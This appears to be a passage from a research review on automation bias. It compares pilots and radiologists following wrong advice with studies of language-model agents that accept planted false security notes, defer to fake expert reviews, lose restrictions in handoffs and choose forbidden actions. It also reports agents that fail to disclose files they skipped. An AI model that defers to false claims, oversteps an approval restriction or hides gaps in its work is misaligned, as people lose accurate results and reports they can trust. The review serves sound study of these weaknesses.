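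Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look at the other evidence, rather than because they see it and discount it. This fits the cockpit experiments well, but these scenarios describe the conflict in a short paragraph that anyone could understand, while real evidence may take skill to interpret. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who avoided a commission error had looked longer at the relevant information than people who made one, and Manzey suggested that some participants had looked at it without taking it in. The radiologists also had the whole mammogram in front of them. Showing a checker the evidence may be enough when it plainly contradicts the advice, but not when it is ambiguous.

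In the car and reactor scenarios, students also showed a bias towards action. When only one source called for action, they favoured that source. In the reactor scenario the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The false fire message also called for action, while the other instruments gave no reason for any. Some of the pilots' compliance may therefore have come from a preference for acting in an apparent emergency.

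Shared responsibility is a third explanation. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, a tendency called social loafing. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. An automated aid might have the same effect as another group member. In the experiment that compared work with and without an aid, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 or higher. But they answered after the session, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than what caused it.

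Social loafing could also explain why pairs did no better than individuals, but so could both members seeing the same prompts. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to hide the aid from one partner while keeping the responsibility shared.

### When following advice is rational

People who follow an adviser that is usually better than they are will sometimes make mistakes as a result, and this alone does not make them biased. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh argued in 2000 that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. Mosier and colleagues replied that for aircraft systems this would mean almost no monitoring. Their reply identifies a troubling consequence of the argument but does not show where the argument goes wrong.

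The weakness of the argument is that reliability is only one of the things that determine whether a check is worthwhile. A check is worth making when

p × c × L > k

where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss that the error would cause, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose advice is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a check catches 90 percent of errors. If an error costs as much as 100 checks, the expected benefit is only 0.09 of a check, so checking is wasteful. If an error costs as much as 100,000 checks, the expected benefit is 90 times the cost. A pilot who can glance at several other instruments before shutting down an engine is much closer to the second case.

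People do adjust their reliance to some extent. In drone flight simulations by Dixon and Wickens, participants began to ignore an aid that gave many false alarms. When the aid often missed failures, they watched the raw data more closely and neglected their other tasks. People can also rely too little on good advice. Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4, now an old model. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access and 74 percent for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

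Trusting automated advice is easier to defend where following it clearly improves results. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. Standard screening already had two readers for each examination. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was the same. A reader who becomes less suspicious when such a system flags nothing is responding to real evidence, even though this will make some of the system's misses harder to catch.

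Following the automated advice is harder to justify in the cockpit experiments. The pilots shut down an engine in circumstances where, by their own account, it was safer not to. Skitka's students followed the aid even though they knew that the gauges on the same screen were always right. They also underestimated the aid, judging it about 82 percent reliable when the true figure was 94 percent.

To distinguish bias from appropriate reliance, a study needs cases where the advice is right, cases where it is wrong, and data on how people do on the same cases without advice. A simple measure, which requires only the first two, is the percentage of cases people get right when the advice is right minus the percentage they get wrong when it is wrong. Someone who follows all advice scores 0 points, and someone who always accepts right advice and corrects wrong advice scores 100. Someone who ignores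 the advice and is right 80 percent of the time scores 60.

| Group | Right when advice was right | Wrong when advice was wrong | Gap in points |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Students with an aid giving wrong recommendations | 94% | 65% | 29 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 75% | 6 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 55% | 28 |

The inexperienced radiologists did not follow every suggestion, since they also went wrong on a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. But they showed no sign of being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Some of the radiologists' errors may reflect harder cases rather than the influence of the advice, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and there were no unaided readings of the same images for comparison. The eye-tracking study did have unaided readings, so its estimate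 is more convincing despite the small sample.

A study also needs a realistic rate of wrong advice and an estimate of how much effort checking takes and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Frequent errors in an experiment make the harm easier to measure, but they also change which policy is best. None of the smaller experiments here could show whether patients or passengers would be better off without the aid. MASAI addresses that question for breast screening, but its published outcomes do not show how often readers caught cancers that the AI had missed. An aid can improve results overall while its user becomes poor at catching its errors, so anyone planning to rely on the user to catch them needs to know how often the user does.

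### What reduced the errors

Skitka's experiment with crews also tested three sets of instructions. One group was told that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments, and they followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. A second group was told that they must check, and they followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group was also taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups, but still 43 percent of the wrong recommendations. Displaying the word "Verify" with every recommendation made no significant difference.

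Making people answerable for their decisions had mixed results. In the 1998 fire-warning study, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would have to account for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

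Having a system explain its recommendations does not reliably help either. In one experiment that Mosier and colleagues review, pilots trusted an emergency landing planner more when it gave its reasoning, which is useful only if the recommendations they trust are right. In another, a rationale changed how much pilots trusted a system but not the quality of their decisions.

Skitka's scenarios suggest that a more promising approach is to put the conflicting evidence next to the advice, so that nobody has to search for it. Goddard and colleagues likewise say that giving people information instead of a recommendation can reduce automation bias. Designers can do this only when they know which evidence is relevant to the decision and the system can display it.

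Omission errors were harder to reduce. In the crew experiment, none of the instructions lowered them, and neither did having a second crew member. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have helped, because it appeared only alongside a recommendation, and omission errors happen when the aid gives none. Preventing these errors requires people to keep checking when nothing seems to be wrong.

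## Whether language models check what they are told

The pilots and radiologists who followed wrong advice mostly had the evidence against it in front of them. According to Premise 1, AI agents also tend to adopt what other agents return. The clearest way to test this is to give a model both a claim and the material needed to check it. In the heat-pump example, that would mean giving the research agent the whole evaluation along with the reader's reply.

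### False notes about real code

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran such a test on language models that audit code for security flaws. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions (self-contained pieces of a program). One function in each pair had a known vulnerability, and the other was its repaired version. An analysis tool they built listed each function's risky operations, the safety checks protecting them and the checks that were missing. A model read the function with these notes, reasoned step by step and judged it vulnerable or safe. The study covers eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

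Some notes were true. The researchers replaced others with false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the missing check, or with false alarms that a repaired function lacked it. A careful reader of the code could refute either kind. For example, one false assurance placed the check on line 12, which only returned the value −1.

Giving the models all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations in the first four configurations.

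| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, with true notes → with a false assurance | Repaired functions cleared, with true notes → with a false alarm |
| :- | :- | :- |
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and in two they raised it. Models typically responded to an alarm by looking at the operation in question, where they found the check, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on. deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. qwen-plus was an exception, disputing 36 percent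 of the alarms and 45 percent of the assurances.

Liu and Gao tested whether false assurances are harder to refute, since it is easier to find a check that exists than to establish that there is none. They asked deepseek-chat, in separate calls, to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2 percent of the true assurances. This suggests that the model could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check. Difficulty may still explain part of the difference. Among 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

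The 11-point drop for deepseek-chat probably overstates the harm of false notes compared with no notes. True notes about a vulnerable function pointed to the missing check, so replacing them also removed a useful hint. That hint raised deepseek-chat's score by about 6 points, though this gain could be chance. The prompt also gave the models a reason to trust the analysis by describing it as "exact for this function's code". But a real tool's mistakes may be harder to refute than these were.

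### Separating deference from suspicion

Accuracy can hide deference. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will detect most vulnerabilities whatever the notes contain, and a false alarm can hardly make it more suspicious. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards the notes' own claims:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

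alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift is calculated on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on repaired ones. The asymmetry is 0 if a model follows false assurances and false alarms equally, and positive if it follows false assurances more.

The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so they wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before running the other seven. In those seven, false assurances raised the share of safe verdicts by 11 percentage points on average, and false alarms lowered the share of vulnerable verdicts by 6. The mean asymmetry, calculated from the unrounded shifts, was +0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. About a third of it comes from models calling fewer functions vulnerable after false alarms,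 rather than from models believing assurances. The exception was kimi-k2.6, which called 79 percent of functions vulnerable even with true notes and whose verdicts shifted little in either direction.

### What made the models check

When Liu and Gao relabelled each assurance as a claim "to verify", deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64 to 82 percent on an initial set of 83 functions. On new functions it rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could be chance. The larger gain may be partly luck, because they chose this wording as the best of four on the same 83 functions they used to measure its effect. False assurances also reduced detection less on the new functions, so the relabelling had a smaller loss to reverse.

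Printing the cited line of code next to each note did not help the models, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Skitka's experiments, by contrast, suggested that people would make fewer errors if the conflicting evidence were easier to see.

A separate verification call worked better. The model first checks each claim against the code, without judging the function. A second call then does the audit, with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78 to 84 percent and detection with true notes fell by 5 points, but both changes could be chance.

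In earlier tests, removing the refuted claims helped about half as much as showing them as refuted, so the correction itself seems to be useful. The method doubles the number of calls. It also cannot catch mistakes that the model fails to recognise when asked, because the same model does the checking.

### Following right and wrong answers alike

Sometimes an agent receives only an answer, with no specific claim to check. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) studied this case with 2,500 multiple-choice questions and four open models, all small and now old. Each model answered alone, then saw answers from six simulated peers, who gave no reasons, and answered again. In one condition all six peers gave the correct answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different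 wrong one.

The models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers with mixed peers and 62.9 percent with six wrong peers, an increase of 47.3 points. Correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected by 18.8 points, from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it.

The gap between 47.3 and 18.8 exaggerates the difference. As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. The baseline also favours their conclusion, because the correct answer already had three votes in the mixed condition, while each wrong answer had one. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the models first got wrong, where they gave the correct answer 51.5 percent of the time when all six peers agreed on it, and switched to a wrong answer 56.8 percent of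 the time when the peers agreed on that instead. The models were about as easy to lead to a wrong answer as to the correct one, which is still a serious weakness in a checker.

Models also varied widely around these averages. When their peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 percent of its correct answers and corrected 98.2 percent of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4 percent and corrected 5 percent. Neither model was good at telling whether its peers were right, since Qwen almost always followed them and Gemma rarely did.

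Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the share of correct answers lost to wrong peers from 63.9 to 36.5 percent, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections. Asking them to reconsider at the end similarly cut the losses to 41.2 percent but reduced successful corrections when peers were correct from 52.7 to 33.4 percent. Some of the changes had little to do with the peers' answers, since the models changed 25.3 percent of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure.

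### Who makes the claim

A model may also treat a claim differently depending on its source. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares which source models rate as more trustworthy (their stated preference) with which source they choose to rely on (their revealed preference).

In mid-2024, eight models rated, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. Every model rated the expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one. One predictor was 90 percent accurate and the other 50 percent, and the algorithm was the more accurate one in half the trials. The models now tended to favour the algorithm, betting on it 70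 percent of the time when the task was to predict student performance.

Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average difference in trust ratings had almost disappeared, and the bets mostly followed the track records. Their regressions imply that when the human expert was the better predictor, a smaller model typically bet correctly about 31 percent of the time in 2024 and 93 percent in 2026. A slight preference for algorithms may remain, now more visible in the ratings than in the bets.

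The newer models can therefore rely on a source appropriately when they see its track record. The research agent in the heat-pump example had no track record for the document reader. Without one, a model may respond to cues that are poor evidence of accuracy. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, some peers had titles such as "team leader". As the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, the models moved towards those peers' answer more often, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong.

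How a wrong answer reaches a model also affects whether the model accepts it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models arithmetic problems along with wrong answers. All nine accepted a wrong answer more often when it came as a tool's output than when a user supplied it. Among user messages, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. Users can mention a calculator without having used one, so this wording is poor evidence that a calculation took place.

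Models were especially likely to accept errors they tended to make themselves. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for similar wrong answers. Correlated errors are therefore more dangerous in a chain, because an agent that shares another's weakness is also more likely to accept the other's mistakes.

### Judges that check and then defer

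Developers also use agents to judge whether other agents have finished their work correctly. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied four such judges, which could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed almost 1,000 completed tasks from five benchmarks three times, then three more times with a note stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The majority verdict in each set of three counted.

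The note overturned 11 percent of the verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right without it. The figure was 24 percent for Qwen3-235B, 28 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, which was the most accurate judge without the note. Sonnet's low figure may partly reflect a preference for its own work, since it had also performed the tasks in two of the benchmarks.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, then marked the work as failed, saying it would "defer to the expert's judgment". A panel of three language models classified 67 percent of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75 percent of Opus's as cases like this, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two open models more often cut their investigation short or invented a reason to change the verdict.

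Kawada and Kellis found an even sharper split between checking an answer and using it. They gave twelve open models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. When asked only to check the proposals, eleven of the models rejected at least 90 percent. When asked to solve the same puzzles with the same proposals in view, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposals they had rejected. These puzzles are much harder to solve than to check, so a model that discarded the proposal might have had no better answer to give. That explanation does not apply to the Claude judges, which only had to keep a verdict they had already reached.

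Some deference to an expert is reasonable, because the judge could not know that the researchers had invented the review, and a real expert might know about a requirement the judge had missed. The notes also corrected some mistakes. Sonnet lost 78 correct verdicts and gained 81, so its accuracy hardly changed. Opus lost 287 and gained 150, which lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

False claims of failure did more harm than false claims of success on four of the five benchmarks. On file-management tasks, for example, they overturned 50 percent of correct verdicts, compared with 18 percent for false claims of success. Liu and Gao found the reverse. One likely reason is that Liu and Gao's false alarms named a particular operation, so a model could settle the matter by finding the check. Brown and colleagues' note stated only that some requirements were unmet, which is hard to rule out because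 a judge can nearly always find something to criticise. No experiment has compared specific and vague warnings on the same task, so this explanation is untested.

Wording also had a large effect. In a related test, Sonnet listed the types of error in failed work. When a note said that every type was present, Sonnet marked about 65 percent of the types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22 percent when a note asked it to verify them. Changing "definitely" to "possibly" in another note reduced its effect from 62 to 22 percent.

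Brown and colleagues also tried a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews. With it, Sonnet abandoned 5 percent of its correct verdicts after reading the note, down from 18 percent, but it also corrected only 12 percent of its wrong verdicts, down from 30 percent. At these rates, a judge that is right in 75 of 100 cases and reads a contradicting note in every case would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain 8 without the instruction, and lose about 4 and gain 3 with it. The instruction is clearly worthwhile in that situation, though the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of false note the judge would face.

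### How far the comparison with people holds

Like Skitka's students, the code auditors often accepted a false claim without looking at evidence that would have exposed it, though they could usually use that evidence when the task drew attention to it. The Claude judges instead examined the evidence, wrote down the right conclusion and then rejected it. More investigation would not address this problem. Both Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts in longer investigations, although difficult cases may have caused both the length and the reversals.

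The causes are also likely to differ. A model does not tire, and the models in these experiments had not spent months using a reliable aid, so fatigue and growing complacency cannot explain their deference. Liu and Gao suggest that training models to agree with users may make them more likely to accept statements that reduce their work, but they did not test this. Because models do not tire, software can require a separate check on the thousandth case just as it does on the first.

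Premise 1 is therefore too broad for agents that can see the evidence. The small models usually followed unanimous peers, while the code auditors and the agent judges kept most of their correct verdicts despite false notes. The same model can doubt a specific alarm but accept an assurance, or resist a number given as a user's opinion but accept it from a tool. All these experiments used planted notes, scripted peers or supplied answers rather than full reports from working agents. A report with reasons could be more persuasive, but it would also give the receiving agent more to check.

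## What is lost when an agent reads through another

Language models that can see the evidence often keep a correct verdict despite a false claim, but an agent that receives only another agent's report has less evidence to use. According to Premise 2, the handoff removes something the receiving agent needs to catch an error. The most direct test compares how an agent performs when it reads the source itself and when it relies on a subagent's reading.

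### Who notices a false record

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, ran this test on Claude Code and Codex. They wrote questions about 180 fictional facts, so that no model could answer from memory. For each fact, they added a false record to a folder of genuine ones, which still included the record with the correct answer. The false record carried two signs that it was not genuine. They counted an error when an agent gave the false answer to a question that it got right without the false record.

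The orchestrator, a strong model, searched the folder itself in some runs. In others it had to delegate the search, either to a weaker, cheaper model or to an equally strong one. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker subagent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of errors out of 180 for two types of false record, A and B.

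| Product and type of record | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker subagent | Orchestrator with equally strong subagent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, A | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, B | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, A | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, B | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |

With type B, Opus 5 made 1 error when it read the files itself and 75 when Haiku read them for it. With type A, Sol made no errors when it read the files itself and 44 when Terra read them for it. Delegation caused no errors in either product when the folder held no false record, so the subagents were not simply garbling the facts.

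Wang and Mannby also built a simple agent program, which let them try more pairs of models. Opus 4.6 made 4 errors in 180 when it delegated to another Opus 4.6, 98 with GPT-4o mini, 118 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b. Since gpt-oss-20b is newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model's age is a poor guide to how carefully it reads. In small tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the orchestrator made no errors in 59 attempts when working alone and 32 in 60 when working through a weaker subagent.

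Delegation did not always matter. Sol was already wrong on 99 of 180 type B questions when it read the files itself, and on 172 with another type of record, which left fewer correct answers for delegation to turn into errors. When the researchers removed both warning signs from one type of record, Opus 5 made 175 errors alone and 173 through Haiku. With another type, Codex made no errors with or without delegation. The large differences appeared where the stronger model detected something the weaker one tended to miss. The exact rates are uncertain because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13 percent of the time.

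### What the report left out

Claude Code makes the subagent's messages available, so Wang and Mannby could compare what Opus 5 noticed in the files with what Haiku reported to it. With type B, Opus 5 pointed out one of the warning signs in all 180 cases when it read the files itself. Haiku's reports included that sign in only 96 cases.

The orchestrator was wrong in 54 of 84 cases (64 percent) when the report left out the sign, and in 21 of 96 cases (22 percent) when the report included it. If the 22 percent rate had held for all 180 reports, the orchestrator would have made about 39 errors instead of 75. Better reports would have helped, but the orchestrator would still have done much worse than when it read the files.

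These figures do not prove that leaving out the sign caused the errors, since Haiku may have left it out more often on questions that were harder for other reasons. With type A, only 55 reports mentioned the sign. The orchestrator was wrong after 7 percent of those and 13 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

How a report arrives also seems to affect whether models accept it. In a separate comparison, models accepted the same false report in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a subagent's result, but in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a fellow agent. This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models accept wrong answers more readily from a tool than from a user.

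The orchestrator also took about half as many steps when it delegated, 3.2 instead of 6.3 with type B. Wang and Mannby hypothesize that delegation suppresses verification, because an agent that never searches the files cannot notice a conflict between them. But an orchestrator that delegates will take fewer steps anyway, because the subagent does the searching. In Claude Code, the researchers had also removed the orchestrator's tools for opening files, so it could only question the subagent further. They have not run a proper test, which would keep the delegation and either force or forbid one look at the original record.

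Wang and Mannby's simulated three-agent test isolates the effect of missing evidence more clearly. A worker read the source, another agent tried to mislead it, and the worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator that had seen neither the source nor the exchange. Five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, served as the aggregator. When the worker had accepted the false answer, the aggregators repeated it in 751 of 757 cases. They made no errors in 780 cases with honest workers, and none in 780 when they received the source along with the misled workers' reports.

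We can infer little about the aggregators' judgment from the 751 repeated errors. The facts were fictional and the report was the aggregators' only evidence, so they had no particular reason to reject it. Any reader in that position, human or machine, would probably have done the same. Giving the aggregators the source removed the errors because they could compare the report with it, though they then had to read the source themselves.

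In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary handoff. They asked 14 models to summarise three documents using a subagent that returned five sentences on each document without its text. The researchers changed one main claim in the subagent's summary. For example, they made it say that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, was introduced in a paper that relied on convolution (an older technique) instead of attention. The models repeated the false claim 40 percent of the time on average, ranging from 23 to 61 percent.

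In some of the other 60 percent of cases, the model may have dropped the claim to shorten a summary, without noticing the error. On questions about long documents, where the answer depended on the false claim, the models adopted it 95 percent of the time, and 92 percent of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without the subagent.

Telling models to check the summaries they received had modest effects. Across six models, an instruction to compare each summary with the model's own knowledge cut adoption of false claims from 39 to 29 percent, but also lowered accuracy with correct summaries from 68 to 64 percent. An instruction to verify conflicts with further tool calls cut adoption only to 35 percent, with no loss of accuracy. The subagent never returned the source text, which probably limited what further calls could achieve.

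Wang and Mannby had more success with remedies in a small test on their file-search task. Without help, the orchestrator made 15 errors in 40 cases. Requiring the subagent to quote the original record cut this to 3, and adding a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable cut it to 1. An orchestrator that read the record itself made no errors in 40 cases. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance, so neither remedy was clearly better. Suspicion might have more drawbacks than quotation in ordinary use, where most records are genuine and an agent that doubts them all would waste time or reject good ones.

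### Delegation or weak readers

Wang and Mannby attribute the errors to the weakness of the subagent rather than to delegation itself. Their best evidence is that subagents as strong as the orchestrator caused almost none. Those subagents also worked from a request the orchestrator wrote and sent back a report, so a handoff alone was not enough to cause the errors.

The weaker model's mistakes do not fully explain the results either. With type B, Haiku alone made 136 errors, while Opus 5 working through Haiku made 75. The paper's title fits the type A results better, because the pair's error rate there was close to the weaker model's.

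Even there, Sol working through Terra often failed on different facts from Terra alone. In Codex, Terra alone got 58 facts wrong. Sol working through Terra got 20 of those wrong, plus 24 that Terra alone had got right. Terra's reading apparently varied from one run to the next, so a second reading might have exposed some of the mistakes, although Wang and Mannby did not try this.

When a weak model reads material in place of a strong one, the strong model can correct only the mistakes that are visible in the weak model's report. Someone choosing a cheap subagent should therefore consider how well it reads the material, and not assume that a better orchestrator will compensate for poor reading.

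A stronger reader is enough to fix the problem only when one agent can settle the question from the files it has. That was true of every question in this experiment, but in the heat pump case even a perfect document reader would have lacked the manager's remark about insulation.

### What accurate reports can lose

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows that two agents can report accurately and still omit all the information needed to answer a question. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50 percent chance that they match. Combining these reports doesn't help determine whether the connectors match, but exchanging the connector types would settle it.

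They measure the loss by comparing the uncertainty that remains after reading the reports with the uncertainty that remains after seeing all the evidence:

loss = H(Y | reports) − H(Y | evidence)

Y is the answer, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about Y for someone who knows Z. In the connector example, the reports leave 1 bit of uncertainty (a yes-or-no question with even odds) and the evidence leaves none. All the available information about Y, 1 bit, is therefore lost.

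Agents can report only their conclusions without losing information that matters to the answer. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70 percent of the time, and the sensors' errors are unrelated. Each agent starts from even odds that a machine is faulty. Two then report a 70 percent chance of a fault, and one reports 30 percent. Multiplying the odds gives 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a 70 percent chance, the same result the raw readings would give. The conclusions are enough here because each piece of evidence bears on the answer separately. They are not enough when the meaning of one agent's evidence depends on another's, as the 30 percent saving depended on whether the school could insulate.

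Chu and Shen tested this with 60 cases in which one agent knew a customer's requirements and another knew a product's specifications. Two Qwen models calculated their probabilities correctly, but when they reported only those probabilities, the best way of combining the reports gave the right answer in 44 cases. A model that received the underlying specifications was right in all 60.

It also helps if the agent with the evidence knows the question. In another task, one agent held a table and the other knew which entry mattered. When messages had to be short, the agents reached the right answer in 74 of 100 cases if the table holder did not know which entry to send, and in all 100 if the other agent asked first. Asking first no longer helped when a more compact format fitted the whole table into one message, at least for small tables.

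### Summaries of summaries

A longer chain can lose evidence that no single agent recognised as important. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text worlds whose hidden rules an agent had to work out by trial and error. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters.

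All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain was at roughly the level the single agent had reached after four. The length limit was not the main obstacle, since a person who knew the rules could write a note stating them in 300 characters. With such a note, the weakest model reached the goal in 96 percent of rounds, compared with under 1 percent without one.

Liu then changed one part of the chain at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not by itself reduce performance. When agents still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. The gain was clearest for the stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47 percent of a world's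 rules when it could consult the record, compared with 24 percent for its ordinary notes.

Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. A detail that seems meaningless in one round may reveal a rule when compared with the next, but by then a writer has left it out of the note. Asking the writers to record their evidence, revise the inherited note or keep a structured list made little difference. Longer notes did help, because they had room for raw, unexplained observations.

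This result applies to tasks where the agents are still working out what matters. A short report may be enough when an orchestrator knows exactly what it needs and a subagent can find it in one document. Summarising an investigation is riskier, and the safest practice is to keep the original record and write each new summary from it.

### When a warning loses its force

An agent can ignore a problem even when the report it receives mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must not send a document until someone approves it. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff note mentions this but describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document.

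In 1,296 simulated office tasks, a reviewer always correctly identified a restriction on what the next agent could do, and the researchers varied how that agent learned of it. When the reviewer's finding was passed on unchanged, no agent chose a forbidden action. When a note left the next agent to sort out the missing approval, the restriction lost its force in 77 percent of cases and the agent chose a forbidden action in 61 percent. Repeated summarising weakened the restriction in 97 percent of cases but led to a forbidden action in only 32 percent.

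Sun and colleagues also took 64 notes, nearly all of which had lost the restriction, and gave each to two agents. The agents recognised the restriction in 6 percent of cases and chose a forbidden action in 85 percent. Restoring the full statement (what was missing, who could approve it, that work must stop, and what to do meanwhile) raised recognition to 99 percent and eliminated forbidden actions. Telling the agents to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to under 2 percent without changing the note. That protects the agent given the instruction, but any later agent that relies on the same note faces the same problem.

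The researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the restriction and told the receiving agents not to stop for a mere caveat, so these rates are not estimates of what happens in offices. The experiment shows how much depends on a few words in a handoff, but not how often ordinary agents choose the wrong ones.

Uncertainty can disappear in a similar way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may be weighing several possible answers when the software requires it to return just one. The next agent then builds on that answer as if it were settled. In the school's case, a document reader that was unsure whether the 30 percent applied to uninsulated buildings could have had no way to report that doubt if the request asked only for a number.

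Agents also fail to pass on information when they delegate. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, examined work in which an orchestrator delegated the programming to a subagent. In 29 of 292 builds, or 10 percent, the orchestrator had a required detail but never passed it on. The true share is probably higher, because the count excludes details that arrived after the subagent had written the code. In one group of tasks, which involved reviewing documents for compliance, builds with this problem scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The affected tasks may also have been harder, so the handoff may not explain the whole difference.

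### When delegation finds more errors

The comparison so far has assumed that an agent that doesn't delegate reads the evidence itself, but on longer jobs agents often do not. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review between 100 and about 500 files, which contained a few planted defects and all fitted within the models' context limits. They forbade subagents in 600 runs and required them in another 600, using the same six Claude and GPT models and five review tasks in both sets.

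| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Files opened at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those reviews that did not disclose the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

All six models found more defects with subagents, probably because the agents read more. In the study's main experiment, where models could choose whether to delegate, agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 2 percent of the time when they had not. The extra reading presumably used more computing power, and an agent working alone might also have improved if told more firmly to open every file.

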